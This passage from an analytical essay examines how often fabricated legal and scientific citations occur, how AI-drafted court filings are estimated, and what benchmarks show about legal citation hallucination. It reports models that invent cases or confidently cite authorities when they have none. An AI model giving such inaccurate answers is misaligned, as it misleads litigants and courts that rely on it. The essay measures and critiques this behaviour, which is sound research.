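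A team led by Maxim Topaz of Columbia University also tested PubMed Central and reported the results in *The Lancet*. One in 277 papers from the first seven weeks of 2026 cited a paper that did not exist, up from one in 2,828 in 2023, according to Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026). CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers* gives the total as 4,046 likely fakes among 97.1 million references since 2023, or about 0.004%. That is far below the 0.27% of Zhao and colleagues, even allowing for the earlier years in the average. HealthDay's *Audit study reveals fabricated references used in number of medical papers* (2026) explains that Topaz's team checked only references with a PubMed number and excluded the other 23%. This is probably the main reason for the gap, because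 an invented paper has no PubMed number of its own, so most of the fakes may be among the excluded references. A court audit that skipped citations missing from CourtListener would have the same flaw.

Smaller audits show how much the results depend on human review. *Testing Our Foundations* (2026), a study of computing education papers, started with 464 suspicious references and confirmed only 30 as hallucinated, in 14 papers. All 30 came from the most recent part of the collection. One of these references had a real title and venue, but every author was wrong. *HalluCitation Matters* (Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe, 2026) found nearly 300 papers with at least one hallucinated citation at three computational linguistics conferences in 2024 and 2025. Half of those papers were from the most recent conference.

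The clearest warning comes from an audit that its author withdrew and redid. İlter (2026), in *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?*, reported in January that 17.0% of citations in 50 survey papers about language models could not be traced, but in November revised the figure to 0.14%, or 13 of 9,012 references. None of the 939 citations originally flagged was fabricated. The original software read the references from PDF files, where lost spaces and stray text corrupted many identifiers, and it extracted nothing from 16 papers.

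The new audit read the references from the papers' source files, but its automatic stage was still unreliable. It marked 49 references as probably fabricated, and these included only five of the 13 real fabrications. The other eight resembled real works closely enough to count as partial matches, and İlter found them only by checking 326 doubtful entries one by one. Court filings usually exist only as PDFs, some of them scans, so the same extraction errors could easily outnumber the real fabrications.

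İlter's findings also differ from those of Zhao and colleagues on how errors are distributed. Eleven of İlter's 13 fabrications were in two papers, while Zhao and colleagues found small numbers of unmatched references spread over many papers. İlter's sample is small, but some of the unmatched references in the larger study could be ordinary matching errors. Subtracting a baseline corrects the total for these errors but not the counts for individual papers. In court filings, a rate of one false citation in a hundred could mean a few disastrous briefs or a small problem in many, depending on how the errors are distributed.

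Zhao and colleagues also estimated how many fabricated references get past moderators and journals. Using 30,981 papers that arXiv's moderators had rejected, they calculated that 78.8% of non-existent references pass moderation, which isn't designed to check reference lists. Among 2,241 bioRxiv preprints with unmatched references, 85.3% of the hallucinated references remained in the published journal version. A court audit could estimate d in a similar way.

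## How much AI-drafted text is filed, and how much is checked first

An audit can estimate the share of all filings that contain a false citation. Estimating how often AI drafts contain one also requires the number of filings drafted with AI (F) and the chance that an error survives the filer's own check (s). Courts don't routinely record either. To estimate F, researchers have looked for signs of AI use in the number of lawsuits and the wording of the documents.

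### More lawsuits without lawyers

*The New Pro Se* (Cohen-Sasson, 2026) analysed about 2.8 million civil cases filed in US federal courts in fiscal years 2008 to 2025, excluding prisoners' petitions. Plaintiffs without a lawyer brought 11.33% of the cases before ChatGPT's release on 30 November 2022 and 16.94% afterwards. In the last quarter of the data they brought 22.30%. They filed an average of 4,152 cases a quarter before the release and 6,423 after it, while the average for plaintiffs with a lawyer fell slightly, from 31,654 to 30,637.

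After ChatGPT came out, the pro se share began to rise by about 3 percentage points a year, up from about 0.08 points a year before, with no immediate jump. One would expect a gradual acceleration from a technology that people take up over several years. The acceleration remained when Cohen-Sasson accounted for the pandemic, and the share was still higher after ChatGPT's release in a model that accounted for differences between districts and types of case. The rise was largest in civil rights cases (from 28.16% to 35.60%) and in a mixed category of claims under various statutes (from 11.23% to 19.51%). The share barely changed in intellectual property cases and fell in immigration cases.

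None of this proves that AI caused the rise. Everyone got access to ChatGPT at the same time, so there are no courts without it to compare, and lawyers' fees or people's willingness to sue may have changed in the same years. *Access to Justice in the Age of AI* (Shah and Levy, 2026) found a similar rise, to 16.8% in fiscal year 2025, and also doesn't claim that AI caused it. The paper reports that all but six states had more pro se cases in 2025 than in any year before ChatGPT. A local cause, such as one court becoming more welcoming, is therefore unlikely, but a national cause other than AI is still possible.

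### Looking for AI style in complaints

Cohen-Sasson then looked at the wording of 12,842 pro se complaints (the documents that open a lawsuit) from the two categories with the largest rise. Cohen-Sasson scored each complaint on three features that other researchers have linked to AI prose: sentences of similar length, words that language models overuse, and a varied vocabulary. The study flagged complaints whose average rank on the three was above the 75th percentile.

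Before chatbots existed, some people already wrote in the style the score flags. Cohen-Sasson therefore measured the share of pre-ChatGPT complaints that the score flagged and subtracted it from the share for later complaints. Among complaints written in free prose, the difference was 13.9 percentage points. It was 15.4 points with a looser threshold and 10.3 with a stricter one.

Complaints on standard court forms serve as a comparison group. A form leaves less room for AI prose, so any effect of AI should be weaker there, and the increase was only 4.3 points. If legal writing in general had shifted towards this style after 2022 for some other reason, the increase on forms would probably have been larger. The comparison is imperfect because people can also use AI to fill in a form, and the printed template text makes any change harder to detect.

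The three features also began to appear together more often. Before ChatGPT, 2.08% of complaints were high on all three, 1.33 times the share expected if the features were unrelated. Afterwards, 8.31% were, 2.60 times the expected share for that period. Three separate changes in writing habits would be unlikely to produce this overlap. Cohen-Sasson also reports a correlation of 0.94 between the quarterly share of flagged complaints and the number of weekly ChatGPT users, but this is weaker evidence, since any two series that rise steadily over eleven quarters will correlate strongly.

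The 13.9% is probably too low as an estimate of AI use. A litigant who asks a chatbot for cases and types them into a complaint in his own words leaves no trace of style, yet he can still file a fabricated citation. There is also a gap between the two halves of the study. The extra 2,271 pro se cases a quarter make up 35% of the later total, so visible AI drafting would account for less than half of the increase even if none of those complaints would have existed without it. Either a lot of AI use is invisible or something else drove much of the rise. (The complaints come from only two categories, so the comparison is rough.)

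Flagged complaints in free prose also contain more citations, with a median of 6.01 citations to cases, statutes and regulations per 1,000 words, against 4.40 in unflagged complaints from the same period. At those rates, a 5,000-word complaint would have about 30 citations instead of 22. If each citation independently had a 1% chance of being false, the chance of at least one false citation would be 26% instead of 20%.

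But an opponent may have less opportunity to find it. Among finished cases, 47.8% of those with flagged complaints ended before the defendant had answered, compared with 39.0% of the others. The defendant's lawyer has little reason to look up 30 citations in a case that ends this early. Judges also dismissed more of the cases with flagged complaints (61.1% against 53.6%).

### Other detectors, other answers

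Shah and Levy ran Pangram, a commercial detector of AI text, on 1,600 federal complaints by lawyers and pro se litigants, 200 from each year from 2019 to 2026. It flagged one of the 800 complaints from before 2023. The flagged share then rose from 1.0% in 2023 to 3.5% in 2024, 10.5% in 2025 and 18.0% in early 2026. With 200 complaints per year, the 95% confidence interval for the 2026 figure is about 13% to 24%.

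The complaints came from an archive of court documents downloaded by users of a browser extension. These users are mostly lawyers, journalists and researchers, so the archive underrepresents pro se complaints. Shah and Levy say their figures are a lower bound if pro se litigants use AI more than lawyers do.

Georgetown Law's *A Response to Access to Justice in the Age of AI* objects that detectors disproportionately flag non-native English speakers and miss much AI-written text. In one test it cites, paraphrasing AI text cut a detector's accuracy from 70.3% to 4.6%. The first objection has limited force here because Pangram flagged almost no federal plaintiffs from before 2023, and they presumably included non-native speakers. The second is harder to answer because old complaints can reveal false alarms but not missed AI text, and lawyers in particular tend to rewrite drafts.

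The highest estimates come from state courts. *AI Might Be Flooding State Court Houses*, from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), describes a November 2026 study by HAI and Stanford's RegLab of complaints from four state courts. In Santa Clara County, California, the share of examined complaints with signs of AI drafting rose from near zero in 2022 to more than a third in 2026. KQED's *AI Is Drafting More Bay Area Lawsuits, Especially for People Without Lawyers* (2026) reports a similar result for San Francisco and notes that the figures exclude debt collection cases. According to Focal News' *Stanford Study Finds AI Use in Bay Area Civil Lawsuits Surged* (2026), the share in Santa Clara rose from 19% in 2024 to 72% in 2026 for self-represented litigants and was about a third for lawyers.

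| Study | Complaints | Share with signs of AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cohen-Sasson | Federal, pro se, free prose, two categories | 13.9% above baseline, from ChatGPT's release to fiscal 2025 |
| Shah and Levy | Federal, lawyers and pro se | 10.5% in 2025, 18.0% in early 2026 |
| Stanford HAI | Santa Clara County, lawyers and pro se | More than a third in 2026 |

The Santa Clara figures are consistent only if self-represented people file a minority of the complaints. Lawyers would then have filed most of the AI-assisted complaints, even though pro se litigants account for most recorded cases of fabricated citations in the United States. This could mean that pro se litigants' AI drafts contain more errors, or that these litigants remove fewer errors before filing. Santa Clara County may also be unusual because it is in Silicon Valley.

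These percentages may not be reliable. The Stanford researchers found that one detector flagged anywhere from 10% to 98% of the same Santa Clara complaints, depending on its settings. To choose between settings, they needed filings that were certainly written with AI, so they took nearly 1,000 from Charlotin's register. Their method estimates how many complaints resemble those filings more than they resemble complaints from before ChatGPT.

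This method is sensible for its original purpose, but its result would be a poor denominator for the register. Filings enter the register because somebody noticed an error, and they may come from people who pasted in chatbot text without editing it. A lawyer who rewrote and checked an AI draft produces text that looks less like those filings, so the method will tend to miss careful users. Dividing recorded cases by such an estimate would make AI drafting look more error-prone than it is.

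All three studies count only complaints, but many of the best-known false citations appeared in later documents, such as the response to a motion in *Mata* and the appeal brief in *Noland*. Cases also now have more docket entries, which include court orders as well as filings. Shah and Levy counted an average of 23.3 entries in the first 180 days of pro se cases in the second quarter of 2025, up from 16.9 before ChatGPT, and 22.5 in cases with lawyers, up from 18.2. F can therefore grow faster than the number of AI-drafted complaints.

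### Asking lawyers what they use

Surveys of lawyers avoid the problems of detection, but they count people or firms, while F is a number of filings. A lawyer who says she uses AI may use it to summarise emails and never to write a brief. She counts once in the survey whether she files two briefs a year or two hundred. Lawyers interested in AI are also more likely to answer, and some who use it against their firm's policy will say they don't. Lawyers whose research database has AI built into its search may not know how to answer.

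One advantage of surveys is that researchers can ask lawyers about particular products. A detector can't reliably identify which tool a lawyer used, and the register seldom records it. Pfefferkorn's sample included 18 cases with ChatGPT, six with Westlaw's AI tools, five with Claude and three with Lexis's AI tools. ChatGPT has three times as many cases as Westlaw, which could mean that its drafts are worse or that lawyers draft three times as many filings with it. To distinguish between these explanations, researchers would have to ask lawyers how many of their last ten filings contained research from each product.

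Some courts require filers to disclose their use of AI. Counting the disclosures would at least give a number of AI-assisted filings, though it would miss those from people who ignore the rule.

### One recorded case per 41,000

The best-known attempt to estimate a rate comes from Clio, a company that sells legal software, including AI research tools. *AI Hallucinations in Legal Filings* (2026) divides about 955 recorded US hallucination cases by the roughly 40 million cases filed since January 2023, which gives one per 41,000, or about 0.002%. It concludes that hallucinations are "extraordinarily rare" as a share of filings. Clio acknowledges that the numerator contains only the errors that somebody caught, and that the denominator includes filings in which nobody used AI.

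Those caveats could change the conclusion. Also, many of the 40 million are traffic, debt and eviction cases with no citations to get wrong. A rough calculation for the federal courts illustrates how much the rate depends on the denominator. Charlotin's register had about 720 federal cases in early June 2026. Shah and Levy's counts imply about 235,000 non-prisoner civil cases a year, or 800,000 from January 2023 to the end of May 2026. Multiplying each year's cases by the share of complaints that Pangram flagged gives about 53,000 cases with AI text.

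| Denominator | Size | Recorded cases | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| All US cases (Clio) | 40 million | 955 | 1 in 41,000 |
| Federal civil cases | 800,000 | 720 | 1 in 1,100 |
| Federal civil cases with AI text in the complaint | 53,000 | 720 | 1 in 74 |

The last row is still not an error rate. Three things make the ratio look too high. Some of the 720 are criminal, bankruptcy or prisoners' cases, which the denominator leaves out; in others the AI text was in a later brief, not the complaint; and Pangram misses some AI text. But the numerator includes only errors that someone noticed and a judge wrote about, which makes the ratio look too low. If only one false filing in ten was noticed and written about, the true figure would be nearer one in seven.

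I would not defend any of these numbers as an estimate.

However, any argument from Clio's ratio that AI drafting is safe depends on the choice of denominator, which changes the ratio by a factor of more than 500.

### What filers do before filing

A lawyer who opens every cited case before signing will catch an invented one. When a lawyer hasn't done this, the judge usually asks why. In September 2025 the news site 404 Media reviewed the explanations 18 lawyers had given to courts. According to Pfefferkorn's summary of the article, lawyers struggle with heavy caseloads, illness, caring for relatives, and having to trust the work of co-counsel, junior lawyers and staff. She adds that in many of the cases she studied, the lawyer had not understood that AI tools can be wrong.

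Most of these explanations appear in the cases described earlier. Schwartz thought ChatGPT was a search engine, and LoDuca signed because he trusted Schwartz. Noland's lawyer relied on other chatbots to check the first one. Pro se litigants can plead ignorance of the law as well as of the technology. Bloomberg Government's *Pro Se Workers’ AI Assists Lead Courts to Warnings, Sanctions* describes a plaintiff, Brownfield, who wants a judge to cancel his fine, citing precedent that grants pro se litigants more leniency.

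These explanations deserve some suspicion because people offer them to a judge deciding on a penalty. Where a sanction requires bad faith, ignorance and overwork are the best available excuses. Clio notes that some lawyers first deny using AI, or blame an associate, a paralegal or a software vendor. The explanations also come only from people who were caught. A lawyer who finds invented cases in a draft and deletes them has nothing to explain, so court orders can suggest why checks fail but not how often they do.

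Partial checking is probably common, and it works badly when errors are rare. Clio gives the example of a brief with 19 citations, 18 of them real. A lawyer who looks up five at random has only a 26% chance (5/19) of finding the false one, and if all five are real, she will be more confident in the other 14.

An experiment can measure how many hallucinations remain after checking, without relying on courts to catch them. In *AI-Powered Lawyering* (2025), Schwarcz and colleagues randomly assigned law students to do legal tasks with OpenAI's o1-preview, with Vincent AI, a legal research tool that uses retrieval-augmented generation, or without AI. They then looked for hallucinations in the finished work. Students who used o1-preview handed in work with some hallucinations, while those who used Vincent AI had about as many as those without AI. The unaided students provide a human baseline that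 the court record lacks. But the students had no client or court deadline, and o1-preview dates from 2024.

Pro se litigants are likely to do worse than these students at both stages. *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* argues that they give a model poorer information and are less able to spot its mistakes. It cites a test in which, 41.1% of the time, models silently filled in facts that the user had left out. In the paper's own small experiment, three models did worse on law exam questions rewritten to resemble pro se submissions. Cohen-Sasson's data also support this. Plaintiffs who had not appeared in the sample before, and who had probably had less chance to learn how to look up a case, filed 79.4% of the flagged free-prose complaints, compared with 70.2% of the unflagged ones.

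### When the combined error is the right measure

The court record reflects the behavior of both models and the people who use them. The chance that an error reaches a judge is the chance that a draft contains one multiplied by the chance that the filer leaves it in, and one of these can rise while the other falls.

A more accurate model can lead to a higher rate of false citations in court filings if its users check its drafts less carefully. If one model puts a false citation in 20% of drafts, but its users distrust it and correct nine of every ten bad drafts, 2% of the filings contain a false citation. If a better model makes this error in only 5% of drafts, but its users trust it enough to correct only one bad draft in five, the rate is 4%, twice that of the first model.

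This combined figure is the useful one for a court, because its staff have to deal with a bad citation whether the model was weak or the lawyer was tired. It is also the one to use for judging a rule aimed at filers, such as the Texas proposal mentioned in *Commit or Abstain?*, which would require signers to represent that their citations, quotations and holdings are not fabricated. If the rule works, s falls and so does the share of false filings, even if the models stay the same. A legal malpractice insurer, or a legal aid group deciding whether to recommend a chatbot to tenants, also needs to know how the tool performs for the people who will use it.

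A developer comparing two versions of a model needs only each version's error rate, e. So does a lawyer who looks up every cited case before filing, because e determines how many hours she will spend checking and rewriting a draft.

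## What controlled tests of legal citation have found

A controlled test measures e, the chance that a model's output contains an error, more directly than any court record. Researchers choose the questions, know which model answered them and check the answers, so the measurement doesn't depend on an opponent or a judge noticing a mistake. Published error rates for legal questions range from below 1% to over 90%, but the models, tasks and ways of counting errors also differ greatly.

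### One set of answers, five error rates

Suppose a model receives 100 legal questions. It declines ten and answers the other 90, giving four citations in each answer, or 360 in total. Six answers contain one invented case each, another 18 contain one real case that does not support the point it is cited for, and everything else is correct.

| What the researcher counts | Calculation | Rate |
|---|---|---|
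| Invented cases among all citations | 6 / 360 | 1.7% |
| Answers with an invented case | 6 / 100 | 6% |
| Answers with an invented or misused case | 24 / 100 | 24% |
| The same, leaving out refusals | 24 / 90 | 27% |
| Failures in which the model still cited something | 24 / 34 | 71% |

In the last row, a failure is either an answer with a bad citation or a refusal. All five figures describe the same output, and a journalist could call any of them the hallucination rate. Liu and colleagues gave 92 drafting prompts to eight generations of ChatGPT models and calculated the rate per citation, but many other researchers calculate it per answer.

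Researchers also disagree about what makes a citation bad. Taranukhin and Shwartz (2026), in *Position*, argue that the authority must exist, apply in the right jurisdiction, be current, have the legal status the model gives it and support the claim. A dissenting opinion, for example, is real but is not the law. *Citation Grounding Measures the Oracle* (2026) argues that even checking whether authorities exist does not reliably measure the hallucination rate, because the result depends on how complete the database is. Gaps in CourtListener cause the same problem in audits of filings.

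### Direct questions about federal cases

Dahl, Magesh and colleagues ran the first systematic test in *Large Legal Fictions* (2024). They drew 5,000 decisions from each of three levels of federal court and asked four models more than 800,000 questions about them. The models were OpenAI's GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, Google's PaLM 2 and Meta's Llama 2, and none had a search tool. Some of the 14 kinds of question asked for basic facts, such as which court decided a case or who wrote the opinion. Others asked for a quotation, an authority cited in the opinion, or the central holding.

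On questions whose answers the researchers could check against existing records, GPT-4 hallucinated 58% of the time and Llama 2 88%. The researchers counted any wrong answer as a hallucination, but not refusals, which were rare.

The 58% is therefore an average over different kinds of questions, not the share of GPT-4's citations that were invented. Naming the wrong judge counted as much as making up a quotation. A model can often guess correctly whether a court affirmed or reversed the decision below, but it can almost never guess a quotation, so a different mix of questions would have produced a different average.

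The researchers had no records to check answers against for five of the harder kinds of question, such as the central holding. They asked each of these questions twice, with some randomness in the model's output, and used GPT-4 to look for contradictions. Two contradictory answers cannot both be right, so this gives a minimum error rate, which was at least 63% for central holdings. The method misses mistakes that a model repeats. GPT-4, for example, tended to say that a lawsuit had ended with the Supreme Court's decision, which is often wrong because the Court sends many cases back to lower courts.

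The choice of cases also affected the results. Dahl and colleagues balanced their sample across years and places, so it contained many obscure decisions. The models did best on Supreme Court cases and worst on district court cases, and their error rates fell sharply for the most prominent tenth of Supreme Court cases. The error rates would probably have been lower if the researchers had drawn cases in proportion to how often lawyers cite them.

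The models did fairly well when asked whether a real case existed, but partly because they tended to say yes about any case. This tendency helps explain why ChatGPT told Schwartz, the lawyer in *Mata*, that *Varghese* was real. The models also often accepted false premises, such as when they were asked about a dissent that the judge never wrote. Llama 2 usually rejected these premises, but often by claiming that the real case or judge did not exist.

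### Legal research tools with retrieval

Legal database companies presented retrieval-augmented generation as the remedy, and LexisNexis advertised "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations". Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2024), in *Hallucination-Free?*, tested such claims on Lexis+ AI and two Thomson Reuters products, Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research and Ask Practical Law AI.

The researchers registered 202 questions in advance, so that they could not pick the ones that happened to produce errors. Eighty were general research questions. Another 70 concerned overruled cases, new developments or disagreements between courts, 22 contained a false premise, and 30 asked for simple facts. The researchers wanted to find weaknesses, so a lawyer's ordinary questions could well produce fewer errors.

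The study counts an answer as hallucinated if it is wrong or cites a source that does not support it. Suppose someone asks whether the US Constitution protects a right to same-sex marriage. An answer of "yes" that cites *Obergefell v. Hodges*, which established the right, is accurate. A "yes" that cites *Miranda v. Arizona*, a case about police questioning, counts as a hallucination even though the statement is correct. A "yes" with no citation is incomplete.

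By this definition, the three products hallucinated on 17% to 33% of questions. Westlaw's tool had the highest rate and was accurate on 42%, while Lexis+ AI was accurate on 65%. Ask Practical Law AI had a much lower hallucination rate than Westlaw's tool, but much of that difference came from questions it did not properly answer. More than 60% of its answers were incomplete. At least 17 of every 100 answers were hallucinated and fewer than 40 were complete, so more than 42% of its complete answers contained a hallucination. For Westlaw's tool, the figure was 44% (33/75).

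The dispute with the vendors was partly about what counts as a hallucination. One Thomson Reuters executive seemed to use the word only for invented cases, statutes or regulations, and LexisNexis promised only that its links led to real documents. Magesh and colleagues object that a tool could satisfy such a promise by linking to *Brown v. Board of Education* in every answer. When they asked Lexis+ AI about notable opinions by Luther A. Wilgarten, a fictional judge, it cited a real case that another judge had decided. That citation is free of hallucination under LexisNexis's definition, but the answer would mislead a lawyer.

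Thomson Reuters refused the researchers' three requests to test Westlaw's tool, so the first results covered only one of the company's products, Ask Practical Law AI, which searches a library of practical guides instead of the full case law. The company gave the researchers access to Westlaw's tool after those results came out. LexisNexis released a "second generation" of Lexis+ AI after the researchers had finished testing the original in April 2024.

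LLRX's *“Hallucinations” by West & Lexis AI?* points out that the study does not cover two newer products, Lexis's Protégé, released in January 2025, and Westlaw's CoCounsel, released that August. The 17% to 33% range may be too high for these. However, beSpacific's *“Hallucinations” by West and Lexis AI?* (2026) describes *U.S. v. Farris*, an April 2026 decision in which a federal appeals court found errors in a brief prepared with CoCounsel, though one brief cannot show how common such errors are.

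### ChatGPT, legal products and lawyers

*VLAIR*, published in October 2025 by Vals AI, a company that evaluates AI products, is one of the few tests that compare AI with people doing the same work. In July 2025, testers gave ChatGPT and three legal research products (Alexi, Counsel Stack and Midpage) 200 questions supplied by law firms. Lawyers from a US firm answered the same questions and could use any tools except generative AI. Other lawyers and law librarians then graded the anonymised answers.

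Accuracy made up 50% of the total score, the quality of the cited sources 40% and presentation 10%. The AI products scored between 74% and 78% overall, and the lawyers scored 69%. On accuracy alone, ChatGPT scored 80% and the legal products 78% to 81%. The legal products scored an average of six points higher than ChatGPT on sources, even though ChatGPT could search the web.

Answers could lose marks for omissions as well as hallucinations, so an accuracy score of 80% does not mean that 20% of the answers contained a hallucination. Vals AI thinks omissions are part of the reason the lawyers scored lower. The lawyers wrote shorter answers, which sometimes left out points on the marking scheme, but fewer of their answers scored zero.

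The study has no results for Westlaw or Lexis. Vals AI lets companies withdraw their products before publication, and the vendors that had signed up for legal research in an earlier round opted out. A company that expects a poor result has a reason to stay out, so the published scores may overstate how well legal products perform as a group. Vals AI also discloses that at least one participant is its customer.

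LawNext's *Vals AI's Latest Benchmark Finds Legal and General AI Now Outperform Lawyers* (2025) reports Vals AI's warning that the results do not extend to drafting court papers or producing formatted citations, the tasks through which fabricated citations usually reach a court. LawNext identifies the ChatGPT model as GPT-4, but Vals AI names only the subscription, ChatGPT Team, so even in a controlled test a product name can leave doubt about which model was used.

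### Do models admit that they have no authority?

Two tests from 2026 examine what models do when they cannot give a good answer, as may have happened when Schwartz asked for supporting cases.

*LegalCiteBench* (Chen, Yin and Zhou, 2026) tested 21 models from memory on about 24,000 items built from 1,000 real US court opinions. In the citation retrieval task, a model reads a legal question based on one opinion and lists the authorities the court cited. The score combines precision (the share of the model's citations that the court also used) and recall (the share of the court's citations that the model found). Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored highest, with 6.8 out of 100.

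This is a hard test, because a model cannot predict which of several suitable cases a judge chose. Suppose the court cited ten cases and the model lists five real and relevant ones, two of which the court cited. Precision is 40% and recall is 20%, which gives a score of 27. An experienced lawyer working from memory would probably do badly too.

The researchers also calculated a Misleading Answer Rate, the share of failed answers that still name a concrete authority:

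Misleading Answer Rate = failed answers that name an authority / all failed answers

On the citation tasks, an answer fails if it scores 40 or less. The Misleading Answer Rate was above 94% for 20 of the 21 models and 89% for the other, GPT-5-mini. An answer can count as misleading without inventing a case, so these figures do not mean that nearly every citation was fabricated. The answer with five real cases, for example, scored 27 and would count as misleading. The rate also leaves out successful answers, so a model that failed on one question in 1,000, and named a case in that answer, would have a rate of 100%.

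The high rates do show that the models seldom left an answer blank. The instructions probably contributed, since they told the models to act as legal research experts and list the citations directly. In a second experiment, Chen and colleagues told three small open models not to guess, and to state when they could not verify a citation:

| Model | Misleading Answer Rate, usual prompt | With the instruction not to guess |
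|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 100.0% | 62.7% |
| Qwen3 14B | 89.8% | 69.9% |
| Mistral 7B | 100.0% | 98.3% |

The instruction only replaced some bad answers with refusals. It did not make the citations more accurate, and the scores stayed near zero. The refusals would still help a court, since they give the user nothing false to file. Larger models might follow the instruction better.

In *Commit or Abstain?*, M. Mikail Demir tested a different situation, in which the model is given several real holdings but none is right. He used CaseHOLD, a set of passages from US opinions in which a court cites a case and summarises its holding. The summary is removed, and the model has to pick it from five candidates. In 1,670 of 5,314 items, Demir replaced the right holding with a similar one from another case, so that a sixth option, "none", was correct.

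When the right holding was not among the options, six generative models still chose a holding in 38% (Gemini 3.8 Flash) to 86% (GPT-4o-mini) of items. Demir also tested four "decision models", which return a probability for each option instead of writing text, and these chose a holding in 30% to 61% of the same items. Jev, the most cautious of the four, also answered "none" in 26% of the items that did contain the right holding. No generative model did so in more than 8%.

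None of these errors is a fabricated citation, because every option is a real holding. They are closer to misrepresented authority, which is also the likely error when a search finds only cases that are similar but don't support the point. However, most of the models were small and cheap, and Demir ran the generative ones at their lowest reasoning setting, so the strongest models of 2026 may do better.

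A second model can catch some of these errors. When Demir accepted Gemini's answer only if a decision model agreed, wrong choices fell from 18.4% to 9.4% of all items. But the share of items sent to a person unnecessarily rose from 3.0% to 12.7%. These percentages depend on how often the right holding is missing, which Demir set at 31%. In real research, that share could be much higher or lower.

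### Models of 2026 with a search tool

Tests that let recent models search are a better guide to how reliable models are at the end of 2026. *Legal Research Bench* (Drozdov, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models released between February and June 2026 on US law. Practising attorneys wrote 413 research questions, each with a list of criteria for a correct answer. The models could search the web and CourtListener and read the documents they found. An answer passed only if it met every criterion and all its cited sources passed verification.

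Claude Opus 4.8 passed on 42.9% of questions, GPT-5.5 on 40.0% and GPT-5.4-mini, the weakest, on 12.6%. Questions have about nine criteria on average, and a model that met each of nine criteria 91% of the time, independently, would meet all nine on only 43% of questions (0.91⁹). A pass rate of 42.9% can therefore come from answers that are mostly right, and Opus 4.8 earned 85.4% of the available marks.

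Many answers failed because they left out a required statute, rule or controlling case. In about 41% of failures, the model missed at least one of the most heavily weighted criteria, which include the central legal conclusion.

The source check gives the closest figure to a citation error rate. Across all 13 models, 27.2% of answers passed outright, and another 4.3% met every criterion but had a source problem, such as a link that was invalid or did not lead to the authority claimed. So about one in seven answers that met every criterion had a source problem (4.3/31.5). This is not a fabrication rate, because a broken link to a real case also fails the check, as did an answer by Kimi K2.6 that cited no authority.

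Search made a large difference. Without it, and with only one attempt at an answer, Opus 4.8's pass rate fell from 42.9% to 8.7%, and the average drop across models was 22.5 points. But more searching did not reliably help. Kimi K2.6 used its tools 112 times per question and passed 15.5% of questions, while Opus 4.8 used them 29 times per question and passed 42.9%.

The newest models appear in a test of Thai law. Akarajaradwong, Nutanong and Chaksangchaichot (2026), in *NitiBench+*, gave 33 models 500 questions based on Thai court decisions. They checked every statute section that a model cited against a collection of Thai statutes containing more than 106,000 sections, and left out citations that the collection could not settle. Even without search, the best models almost never cited a section that does not exist:

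| Model, answering from memory | Non-existent sections | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0 of 6,157 | 0% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 1 of 4,940 | 0.02% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 1 of 3,692 | 0.03% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 3 of 3,995 | 0.08% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | not given | 0.2% |
| GLM 5.3 Flash | not given | 14.9% |
| Nemotron 3 Nano Omni | not given | 53.0% |

The task and the counting rule are the same in every row, so the differences between rows come from the models. With a search tool available, all 13 proprietary models and two open models from DeepSeek invented none or almost none of the sections they cited. Several small models that rarely or never used the tool still invented up to about 24% of theirs.

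This is the best evidence that leading models have nearly stopped inventing authorities in at least one legal setting. The finding may not fully apply to US cases because, as in the Colombian benchmark, a wrong guess at a statute's section number often matches a real section. Obscure rulings are also harder for models to recall than national statutes. The results for models with search may transfer better, because a model can copy a case citation from a search result as easily as a section number.

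Choosing the right law remains harder for the models than finding law that exists. When the proprietary models could search, 36% to 61% of the sections they cited, depending on the model, were ones the court had relied on. Many of the others may still have been relevant, so they are not all errors. Akarajaradwong and colleagues also gave the models the sections the court had relied on, so that a failed search could not cause mistakes, and the proprietary models then reached the court's verdict in 72% to 92% of answers.

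A model can also use the correct section and still reach the wrong answer if the law has changed. In one case, a woman died without a spouse, children, parents or a named beneficiary, and her sister claimed a lump sum from Thailand's Social Security Fund. The court rejected the claim in 2014 because the section then in force did not include siblings. An amendment in 2015 added them. A model that read the current text wrongly concluded that the sister should receive the money, an error that checking whether the section exists would not catch.

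### What tests control and what they leave out

A controlled test records every answer, including correct ones and refusals, so researchers can calculate how often a model makes errors. They can also change one condition at a time. Drozdov and colleagues asked each model the same questions with and without search tools. In court filings, people who use a tool with search may differ from those who don't in their training, their cases and the care they take, which could make the effect of search hard to isolate.

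A test has to stay secret to remain reliable, because developers can train models on published questions. Akarajaradwong and colleagues keep their 500 questions private for this reason. They cite an experiment in which researchers wrote a private version of a public arithmetic test, and several model families scored up to 13% worse on it. Drozdov and colleagues have released only five of their 413 questions.

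The questions in these tests are usually clearer than those of real users, especially pro se litigants, because an attorney who writes a test question knows which facts matter. The two earlier studies used false premises to imitate users' misconceptions about the law, but researchers wrote those too.

Most tests also stop after one exchange, and Vals AI allowed no follow-up questions. In *Mata*, ChatGPT fabricated citations only after Schwartz made follow-up requests, so a test that ended after the first answer would have found none.

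Test answers are often much shorter than court papers. Chen and colleagues generally limited each answer to 400 tokens, or roughly 300 words. In *Legal Research Bench*, the models cited between four and eleven authorities per answer on average. A brief with 30 citations is more likely than such an answer to contain a false one, even at the same rate per citation. That rate may also be higher in a long document, for instance if the model matches cases to the wrong points.

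These tests usually grade what the model wrote before anyone has had a chance to correct it. A rare exception is the experiment by Schwarcz and colleagues, in which law students used AI and handed in finished work.

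## Whether newer models invent fewer citations

To find out whether newer models invent fewer citations, a researcher has to know which model produced each one. This is easy in a controlled test but usually impossible from court records, because a judge can establish that a case does not exist without learning where it came from, and many people who file invented cases are reluctant to explain how they got them.

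### Which tools the register names

Charlotin's register has a column for the AI tool. Vaquill counted its entries for the 587 US rows involving lawyers in October 2026, and about four in five had no product name:

| Entry in the tool column | Rows |
|---|---|
| "Implied" | 321 |
| "Unidentified" | 145 |
| At least one named tool | 117 |

The other four are presumably blank. Burton reports in *AI Hallucinations Dominate as the Key Challenge in Legal Cases* that Charlotin writes "implied" when the court suspects AI but nobody has admitted using it. "Unidentified" seems to cover people who admitted using AI without naming the tool. So in more than half of the rows, even the use of AI is inferred.

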